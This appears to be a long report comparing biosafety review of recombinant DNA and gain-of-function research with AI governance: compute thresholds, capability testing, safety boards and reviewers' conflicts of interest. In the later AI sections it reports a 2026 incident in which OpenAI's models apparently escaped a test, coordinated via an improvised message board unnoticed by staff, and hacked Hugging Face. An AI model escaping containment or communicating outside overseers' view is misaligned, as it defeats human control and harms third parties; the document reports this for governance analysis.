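In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a researcher at Montana State University, put a genetically altered strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* into 14 elm trees on campus. He wanted to see whether it would combat Dutch elm disease. According to GAO, Strobel had asked an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about the rules, and the official had told him he needed the agency's approval first. He applied on June 15 and started on June 18 without waiting for an answer. He wrote to the university's IBC on July 13, more than three weeks later.

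Nobody had approved the release. The university did not officially set up an IBC until December 1986, although its researchers had worked with recombinant DNA for several years. The committee's chair had sent letters to every department asking about relevant projects, and Strobel hadn't replied. The chair told GAO that the committee had no other way to learn what researchers intended to do. When GAO's questionnaire arrived that spring, the chair had answered that the committee expected no release proposals in the next two years.

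The committee then concluded that the NIH Guidelines probably didn't apply, because it did not believe that the strain contained recombinant DNA. It thought the EPA's rules did apply, because the bacterium was a genetically engineered pesticide. Strobel had therefore ignored a requirement that the EPA had explained to him, but it is doubtful that the NIH Guidelines required anyone to ask the university's committee whether the release was safe. Whether the committee had to review the work depended on how the organism was made, even though much of the risk came from where it would be released.

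Strobel at first called the release an act of civil disobedience and said he hadn't wanted a review to interfere with his field tests. He later admitted he was wrong. He had also done similar experiments in four states, starting as early as 1983. The university's president reprimanded him, and the EPA told him to get his committee's review and a cosponsor before applying again. The committee's chair was disappointed by this response, even though the risk in this case was low. The chair argued that if low-risk cases went largely unpunished, researchers would start deciding for themselves which experiments needed a review.

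### Bird flu and coronaviruses

In the bird flu case, the researchers appear to have followed the rules. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. NIH funded both projects. Wisconsin's IBC had approved Kawaoka's work, and Fouchier's group had Dutch permits to work with genetically modified organisms.

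These approvals did not depend on whether such a virus should be made or whether publishing the method would be safe. In 2004 a National Research Council committee had proposed that IBCs screen for seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that make a pathogen more transmissible, but the government had not made this compulsory. The federal advisory board on biosecurity received the papers only in late 2011, after they had been submitted to journals. It first recommended leaving out the methods, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions. The first DURC policy came out that month, when both experiments were already finished and the only remaining decision was how much to publish.

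The controversy, along with unrelated accidents at government laboratories, led the White House to pause federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a continuing dispute about one project that NIH left out of the pause. At the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers with NIH funding inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. (The spike protein helps the virus attach to a host's cells.) The altered virus could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have applied to the project. Others reply that the original WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria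 for the pause.

Much of this dispute is about the baseline. A list of effects that refers to enhancement is incomplete unless it specifies what to compare the new organism with. If researchers can choose the comparison themselves, they can often choose one that avoids a review.

The same problem came up at Boston University in October 2022, when a team posted a preprint about a hybrid virus made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original 2020 strain of the COVID-19 virus. In a type of mouse unusually vulnerable to the virus, the hybrid killed 80 percent of the animals, while the original strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The university said that the research had made the virus less dangerous, which was true compared with the original strain, but the hybrid was far deadlier to these mice than Omicron, the variant then circulating.

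The university's IBC and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. But Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and so had no duty to clear it with the institute, whose grants had helped develop some of the tools. The COVID-19 virus wasn't one of the 15 agents in the DURC policy. The 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens might have applied, but only if the government was funding the work. As the university read the rules, nobody had to ask in advance how the hybrid might compare with Omicron, or whether the expected knowledge justified making it.

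These cases call for different remedies. Montana State's committee needed a way to find out about projects that researchers had not reported. The committees at Wisconsin and Boston knew about the bird flu and hybrid coronavirus experiments and approved them. Review there needed a rule requiring someone to consider the dual-use question before the experiment began.

### What biosafety staff reported in 2024

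A survey from March and April 2024 gives some idea of how dual-use review worked under the 2014 policy. The researchers contacted 1,096 people from a professional association for biosafety and from NIH's list of IBC contacts. Of these, 541 answered at least part of the survey, including 520 who worked in the United States. Many respondents skipped questions, so the sample for any one finding is much smaller.

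When asked whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy, 126 respondents said yes, 231 said no and 50, about one in eight, didn't know. A similar proportion didn't know whether their workplace did research that might produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Some of these people had no responsibility for biosecurity, which makes the result less alarming, but researchers would still be likely to consult them.

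Many institutions reviewed more than the policy required. Of the respondents from private nonprofit institutions, 52 percent said their institution also reviewed experiments outside the policy's lists, compared with 46 percent at public institutions and 27 percent at for-profit companies. The figure was 20 percent where one person handled all biosafety and biosecurity, and 66 percent where a team of four did. Larger teams also tended to work at institutions with more dual-use research, so it isn't clear that hiring more staff would by itself lead to more reviews.

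Survey respondents from at least 49 institutions said that their workplaces did experiments that could produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, yet only three institutions had submitted such research to the Department of Health and Human Services for review. Respondents may have understood the definition more broadly than the department does, much of the work may have needed no federal review because it had no federal funding, or the department may have been missing most of the research it was supposed to see. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, although about a third of the respondents who reported such experiments worked for private companies. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, so a review requirement that depends on federal funding leaves out a lot of research.

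On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the DURC policy's effectiveness in reducing risk at 2.8 on average and the pandemic pathogen framework's at 2.65.

### Counting computing power

The main legal trigger in AI is the amount of computation used in training, and it works rather like the 10-liter rule. A company can estimate that amount before a run starts, and regulators don't need to predict what the model will be able to do. California's threshold also covers the computing power that a company "intends to use", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so a planned run can meet the threshold from its first day.

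Suppose a company trains a model with 170 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (1.7 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or about 4 × 10^25 operations. The company then uses another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 5 × 10^25. This exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, but it is below the threshold of 10^26 that California uses to define a frontier model.

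The result can change if the company keeps training. California's count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If the company uses 6 × 10^25 more operations on RL, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses California's threshold without any new pretraining. A compliance team that counted only pretraining would miss this because its total would still be 4 × 10^25.

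The total is harder to determine if a larger model first uses 6 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic text for training the smaller one. The recitals of the EU's AI Act explicitly include those operations in the total. California's definition, as Orrick summarizes it, doesn't mention synthetic data. The smaller model's total in California could be either 5 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, depending on how a court interpreted "material modifications" and the original run.

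These details matter because some of the most capable models are near or below California's line. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's training runs. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 operations. A participant in a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) relayed a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining, as California's count does. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the computation behind any synthetic data, so it may not match the EU's count.

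Kaplan's figure doesn't exempt Anthropic from the Californian law. "Most" leaves room for larger models, and Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, thought that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. One model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law's requirements for safety frameworks and public reports apply only to frontier models, so a developer could have to meet them for its largest model but not for a cheaper one that is nearly as capable. Anthropic's own policy can still cover the cheaper model, but that coverage is voluntary.

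The participants disagreed about how bad this was for regulation based on computing power. backslashN called it really bad news for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods that became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If so, a company could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations. These are an outsider's guesses, but the arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Another threefold improvement would reduce the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold, and two more after that would bring it below the EU's.

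Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of these would presumably be unremarkable by then, and reviewing them all would leave reviewers less time for the most capable ones. California's law requires the Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year, and Orrick expected this to matter because a growing number of companies would exceed the law's threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that the department should also consider capable models that never reach that threshold.

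Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why training computation has become a weaker measure of a model's capability. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training computation, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, further training in reasoning, and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. These methods can add a lot of capability, and regulators' counts of training computation often leave them out.

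Computing power can still be a useful trigger for review. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use it only to identify models that might be risky and deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then help decide which safeguards they need. The paper also recommended updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. The 10-liter rule works similarly, since an IBC reviews a large culture because of its volume but judges it on other grounds. The paper's advice is still sound for models above the threshold, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous model below it.

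### Testing for capabilities

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is closer to what a safety reviewer wants to know. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability threshold alone can't determine whether a training run needs review before it starts. The developer has to predict what the model will be able to do, which has the same weakness as the forecasting rules in biology, because the people making the prediction usually want to go ahead.

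AI developers can base a prediction on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as the model improves. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

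Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it reflects how efficient the training method is. A model that reached a given loss with a third of the computation would meet the same limit. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network. Kaplan thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to compensate for.

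Developers can also test a model at intervals during training, as several already do. This works only if they test often enough and try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. If a developer tests only after RL, the model could pass a threshold weeks before the developer finds out. Acting on early signs is safer, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it treated Astra as possibly critical before finishing the tests.

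A company also has to decide whether a run must meet every trigger to be reviewed, or only one. The DURC policies covered only research that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. If an AI company reviewed only runs that were both large and likely to produce a dangerous capability, it would miss dangerous models trained with little compute, for the same reason that the DURC policies missed coronaviruses. Reviewing any run that meets either condition would catch more of these models but require more reviews. A company could also presume that every successor to a model that had crossed a capability threshold needs a review. Staff could apply this rule, much like an agent list, without predicting what a run will produce.

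### Work that skips the review

Some AI cases look more like Montana State, in that a rule or board already existed and the work went ahead without it. Before OpenAI had its current Safety Advisory Group, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, to approve releases of its most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval.

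Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

There is no public evidence that these tests hurt anyone, and the company may have thought they were too small to count as a release. Strobel's test was also small, at 14 trees, but the rules existed so that someone other than the researcher would decide whether size mattered. A rule that covers "releases" needs to specify whether it includes trials with a small number of real users, because otherwise the product team will decide for itself.

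A second case concerns who may declare a model exempt. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to reports relayed in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026), she said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no. This is one witness's account in a bitter dispute. If it is right, the safety board's access to the model depended on a conversation between two executives, and requiring a written exemption from the lawyers, copied to the board, would have exposed the error at once.

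Legal triggers can miss AI incidents too. California's SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

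## Choosing reviewers and handling conflicts of interest

A committee's decision on a project depends partly on who the reviewers are and what they would lose by rejecting it. Three kinds of conflict of interest can affect their judgment. In self-review, a member judges their own project or a close colleague's. In an institutional conflict, the organization gains money and standing from the work, so everyone on its payroll has some reason to want it approved. In client dependence, an outside reviewer needs the organization's continued business or goodwill. Recusal, the standard remedy, deals well with only the plainest cases of self-review.

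### What recusal can fix

The recusal rule in the NIH Guidelines removes the most biased votes but still lets the committee question recused members. It doesn't cover a member who works in the same department as the investigator, or one who expects the investigator to review the member's own protocol next month.

NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014) asks institutions how they handle a "personal or financial interest", which sounds broader. The guidance beside that question is about minutes and public attendance instead, probably because of a copying mistake, since the same paragraph appears beside a later question about meetings. Institutions therefore had to decide for themselves what counts as a personal interest.

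Recusal does not help with an institutional conflict, because most members would have to step aside. On a committee of five with two unaffiliated members, only those two would remain if everyone who worked for the institution recused themselves. NIH has a similar conflict, since it both funds the research and oversees the committees. A 2026 federal policy has a separate conflict rule for institutional review entities.

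Zach Adelman, the former chair of Virginia Tech's biosafety committee, faced a pressure that the recusal rule doesn't cover. Soon after he joined the committee in 2007, NIH found that it wasn't working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. Investigators there had grown used to what Adelman described to Undark as "minimal review, rubber-stamping."

When Adelman became chair, he was seeking tenure, which required the approval of more senior colleagues. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough, and some of these conversations became confrontational. He had no stake in their projects and so no reason to recuse himself, but the people he reviewed could affect his career.

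Adelman concluded from experience that IBCs can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. But this is one person's recollection, and a chair with less support might have let more through without anybody noticing. NIH notes in its self-assessment tool that many institutions count IBC service toward promotion and tenure, which rewards people for serving but doesn't protect them when they refuse a project. NIH also recommends that a senior official appoint members for fixed terms to bring in fresh perspectives, though a fixed term might also make it harder to remove someone after an unpopular vote. A university could go further by appointing only tenured faculty as chair.

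### Who fills the outside seats

The Guidelines rely mainly on unaffiliated members to address institutional conflicts of interest. GAO's 1987 survey describes these members in detail. GAO promised the committee chairs confidentiality, and 261 replied, 205 from the public sector and 56 from companies. GAO also reviewed the membership records on file at NIH.

The records showed that the unaffiliated members came mostly from genetic engineering, the background that chairs considered least important for them. Chairs thought public health mattered most, but only about a quarter of the committees had an unaffiliated member from that field. A genetic engineer from a neighboring institution doesn't benefit from the host's grants, but probably shares the host's view that such research is worthwhile and mostly safe.

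The committees also lacked some of the expertise their chairs wanted. While 116 chairs, or 45 percent, considered it very or moderately important to have an ecologist, only one committee had one. The shortage mattered because researchers were starting to release engineered organisms outdoors. Of the 38 chairs who expected to review a release within two years or weren't sure, 27 believed their committees had the necessary expertise. Officials at NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agricultural Research Service thought committees probably or definitely lacked it. The shortage of ecologists suggests that the officials were closer to the truth.

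Still, 76 percent of chairs would have kept their outside members even if NIH had dropped the requirement. In the public sector, 65 percent of chairs agreed that outsiders promoted impartial review of colleagues' proposals, as did 82 percent at companies. Fewer chairs, 42 percent in the public sector and 63 percent at companies, agreed that outsiders sometimes raised scientific issues that nobody else would have.

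But 44 percent of the public-sector chairs also agreed that their outside members had contributed very little, so some must have agreed with both the praise and the complaint. Outside members may have contributed little partly because they couldn't follow the discussion. Only 26 percent of public-sector committees and 36 percent of company committees required investigators to write their submissions in terms that nontechnical members could understand.

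Undark found in 2022 that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Adelman didn't think any institution had fulfilled NIH's hopes for public participation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers free training to residents about to join an IBC, but recruiting critics can be difficult. After flyers wrongly warned of local bioweapons research, Sam Lipson, who chaired the city's own biosafety committee, invited two people responsible for them to serve on an IBC, but they declined.

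Some committees now have a wide range of expertise. Virginia Tech's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) lists members from virology, bacteriology, parasitology, entomology, emergency management and public health, along with a local unaffiliated member. This breadth also helps when a committee reviews its own members' work, since an entomologist has less reason than another virologist to favor a virologist's project.

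It is hard to tell how much institutional conflict affected decisions. In the 1987 survey, 93 percent of public-sector chairs and 98 percent of company chairs said their committees rarely or never denied approval. This could reflect leniency, but most of the work was low-risk, and most committees at least sometimes made approval conditional on changes to the project. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that institutions also have a selfish reason to keep their committees strong, because weak ones can lead to trouble. That reason is stronger for accidents that people would notice and trace back to the laboratory than for harm that would show up elsewhere or years later.

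### The companies that registered

One might expect companies, with profits at stake, to follow voluntary rules less closely than universities. GAO found the opposite among those that had registered a committee with NIH:

| Practice in 1987 | Public sector | Registered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had two unaffiliated members | 93% | 98% |
| Adopted emergency plans for laboratory accidents | 41% | 73% |
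| Monitored the health of laboratory staff | 30% | 66% |
| Had containment rules stricter than NIH's | 20% | 50% |
| Raised containment above NIH's requirement for some projects | 19% | 36% |

The gaps are large, but GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered. Those that did were probably more careful than the rest, although some weren't volunteers, since 18 of the 56 company chairs said they had to comply. Most of the figures are also chairs' reports about their own committees. The survey is good evidence that a company can review its own work conscientiously, but it doesn't establish that companies usually did, because nobody surveyed the unregistered half.

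### Committees for hire

Some companies and clinics hire a committee instead of setting one up themselves. Demand grew with gene therapy and mRNA vaccines, because many trial sites need an IBC's approval. By Undark's count in 2022, three firms maintained more than 1,000 IBCs. One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, started with a single client in February 2017. Its founder, Chris Jenkins, said it had grown to more than 500 committees and 37 full-time employees. Clients paid around $6,000 a year, and committee members received about $150 per meeting.

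A competitor, Advarra, used a core group of experts who served on hundreds of committees, and added local representatives from a network covering every major US city. It aimed to review proposals within six business days. These committees largely avoid self-review because the experts don't work alongside the investigator, but the firms that run them depend on their clients. Critics pointed out that a firm known for rejecting proposals could lose business.

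Daniel Eisenman, who ran biosafety services at Advarra, replied that pay did not depend on a committee's decisions, and that rubber-stamping would hurt the company's reputation and make its reviews less valuable. The prices partly support his argument, because no single client has much leverage. If 500 clients each pay $6,000, the firm takes in about $3 million a year, so losing one would cost it 0.2 percent of that. But clients as a group want quick approvals and can compare firms, so a firm that was consistently stricter than its competitors might still lose business. A reputation for rigor helps only with clients who want rigor or fear that somebody will check.

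David Gillum, then the chief safety officer at Arizona State University, wondered whether hired committees truly represented the institution and the community. Firms had asked him to serve as a community member, although he was a past president of the national biosafety association. He still believed the firms met NIH's requirements, which don't reserve community seats for laypeople.

### Reviewers on an AI company's payroll

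Most internal reviewers at AI developers are executives or other employees, so the institutional conflict is at least as strong as on an IBC. When Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, it put its chief science officer in charge of a policy that limits research he helps lead.

Employees of AI companies often own shares or options, so delaying a product can cost them money. A professor on an IBC usually gains nothing directly from a colleague's grant. The equity held by members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group isn't public knowledge.

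OpenAI's proposed review of training runs clearly involves self-review, because the head of research is among both the people responsible for a run and the people who can veto it. An IBC would make that person step aside. The conflict does less harm here than it would on a committee that decides by majority vote, because a veto can only stop a run. If bias keeps the head of research from vetoing a run, the head of safety or the chief scientist can still do so.

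Stelling and colleagues also scored the 12 safety frameworks on whether their written terms provided for independent scrutiny. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent and was the only company to describe a similar post in detail. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0 percent on internal audit.

Reviewers employed by the company can also lose their jobs. A tenured professor who rejects a colleague's experiment can expect an unpleasant meeting but not dismissal, while AI company employees have nothing comparable to tenure. In their letter about their dismissal from OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues maintain that they had followed the company's norms, and that it was still developing its policies on outside contacts while they worked with independent investigators. They argue that if conduct that seemed normal one month can lead to dismissal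 the next, everyone else has to guess what is allowed.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The board committee above these employees began with an obvious conflict of interest. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would review. It was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman later left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

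The committee gained a stronger legal position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, reviewed the commitments in September. Several concern the committee's independence:

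- The committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits only on the foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings. Fortune (2025) reported that this includes access to what the company's board learns about AI safety decisions.
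- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

On paper, this makes the committee more independent than an IBC, because a university official can appoint all of an IBC's members. Kolter testified in the Musk lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. The details of these cases aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company disagreed with the delays or would have accepted them anyway.

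The main weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At the time of Not For Private Gain's review, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. If the foundation wanted to remove a company director, most of the people deciding would be that director's colleagues, and the director might also take part in the decision.

Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are customers too. Customers may well want the next model soon, even though they don't want an unsafe one.

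The foundation has a financial interest of its own, because it funds its charitable work from a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. Even a director who cared only about the mission might hesitate over a long delay that reduced the stake's value.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. The foundation says he will only observe the company's board, without a vote, so he seems to fill the second foundation-only seat that the restructuring agreements required by late October. He isn't a complete outsider, since he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable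 behavior and results."

Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict, but the government loses the help of an expert in evaluations even for other companies' models.

The committee may also lack the resources to investigate on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. NIH's self-assessment tool for universities includes a question about how many people support the IBC. A committee without staff depends largely on what the company tells it. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face hack.

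OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security, or whether starting a large training run does.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is further from daily decisions, and its members have fewer financial conflicts because they hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over appointments but doesn't make them. The trust's main power is to select directors. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined in 2026. They serve alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the co-founders who run the company.

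Anthropic's founders will keep a great deal of power after the company sells shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

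*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is least independent when the whole company disagrees with it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over running Anthropic once enough founders have left. He regards it as a good governance body but not as an AI safety body.

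This seems a fair description of how the trust would have to act. An IBC that dislikes an experiment can refuse it at the next meeting. If the trustees disliked a training run, they could ask for an outside review of a Risk Report or try to persuade the leadership. Otherwise they would have to choose new directors, who could then pressure or replace the chief executive, but the run would probably be over by then. OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly, but its members have more conflicts of interest, so neither company has combined financial independence with a quick veto.

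### Evaluators who want to be invited back

AI developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Evaluators could depend on developers more than a commercial IBC depends on its clients, even if the developers don't pay them. Clinical Biosafety Services had hundreds of clients, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of what it exists to study.

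The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organizations, has published an independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers.

In a METR assessment of Anthropic that November, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure. But disclosure only warns readers, whereas recusal would have removed the evaluator from the assessment. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

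Ties to competitors can also bias a review. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

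Disclosure rules do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a partial safeguard because it lets readers judge how much weight to give a favorable finding.

### What insiders know

Despite these conflicts, frontier developers have good reason to include insiders among their reviewers. When nobody at Virginia Tech was familiar with a pathogen, Adelman could send the protocol to someone at another university. A developer can't easily do the same, because its training methods are secret and many of the outsiders who would understand them work for its competitors.

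Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument for employees, writing that safety staff "see risks before anyone else."

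The Hugging Face incident supports them up to a point. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face became public in July. Insiders had the crucial information weeks before anyone else and misjudged it. They may simply have underestimated the danger, as outsiders could have, but they also worked for the company that wanted the test finished.

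Biosafety committees can use an insider's knowledge without giving the insider a vote by having the investigator attend the meeting and answer questions. In GAO's survey, 71 percent of company committees that held meetings had investigators there all or most of the time, compared with 20 percent in the public sector.

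## Assessing the risk and reaching a decision

Under the NIH Guidelines, the investigator makes the first risk assessment, so an IBC begins with a document written by someone who wants its approval. Its members have to work out what could go wrong, whether the laboratory's precautions are good enough, and what to ask for if they aren't.

### What a good assessment contains

The members usually start with what the agent does to people, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. NIH's risk groups give them a starting point, but each group describes the ordinary organism, which the experiment may change. Undark's reporter watched the IBC at NYU Langone consider a laboratory's request to work with a strain of the COVID-19 virus adapted to infect mice. The members couldn't determine from the risk group alone how that adaptation affected the danger to people.

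The procedure can matter as much as the agent. A virus in a sealed flask is easier to contain than the same virus in a live mouse, which can spread it by breathing, biting and soiling its bedding. Needles and centrifuges add more ways for a worker to become infected.

The members then compare these hazards with the laboratory's plan. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, an article on applications to research committees, recommends that they check the facilities, staff training, supervision, protective equipment, and procedures for spills and other incidents. Tulane University, which does recombinant DNA work at BSL-3, requires its biological safety officer to sit on the committee.

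A committee can judge equipment from a form more easily than it can judge competence. A training certificate shows that someone took a course, but not that they can handle an infected animal. Zach Adelman's committee at Virginia Tech therefore looked at researchers' experience as well as their training and laboratory space.

A committee that finds a weakness can approve the project on conditions. It might require staff to finish their training first, move the work to a BSL-3 room, or tell the laboratory to stop and report back if the altered virus grows faster than the original. A stopping condition is especially useful when nobody can predict the result. Conditions work best when somebody can check them, so "stop if growth doubles" is better than "proceed with caution".

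Much of this can happen before the meeting. At UMass Dartmouth, the chair, the biosafety officer and another official first check that a registration is complete, assess the agent, the biosafety level and the investigator's qualifications, and look for anything that would delay approval.

### How well committees did it

A group of researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many conducted expedited reviews without input from the full committee. Both practices violated NIH's requirements. Nearly 30 of the institutions surveyed in 2010 said they had no formal way to ensure that the right experiments reached the IBC.

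Undark gives no response rates or percentages, so "many" could mean a fifth of the committees or most of them. The 2010 figure is more informative because it counts institutions that admitted a basic failure. The true number was probably higher, since institutions without a working process had less reason to answer a survey about it.

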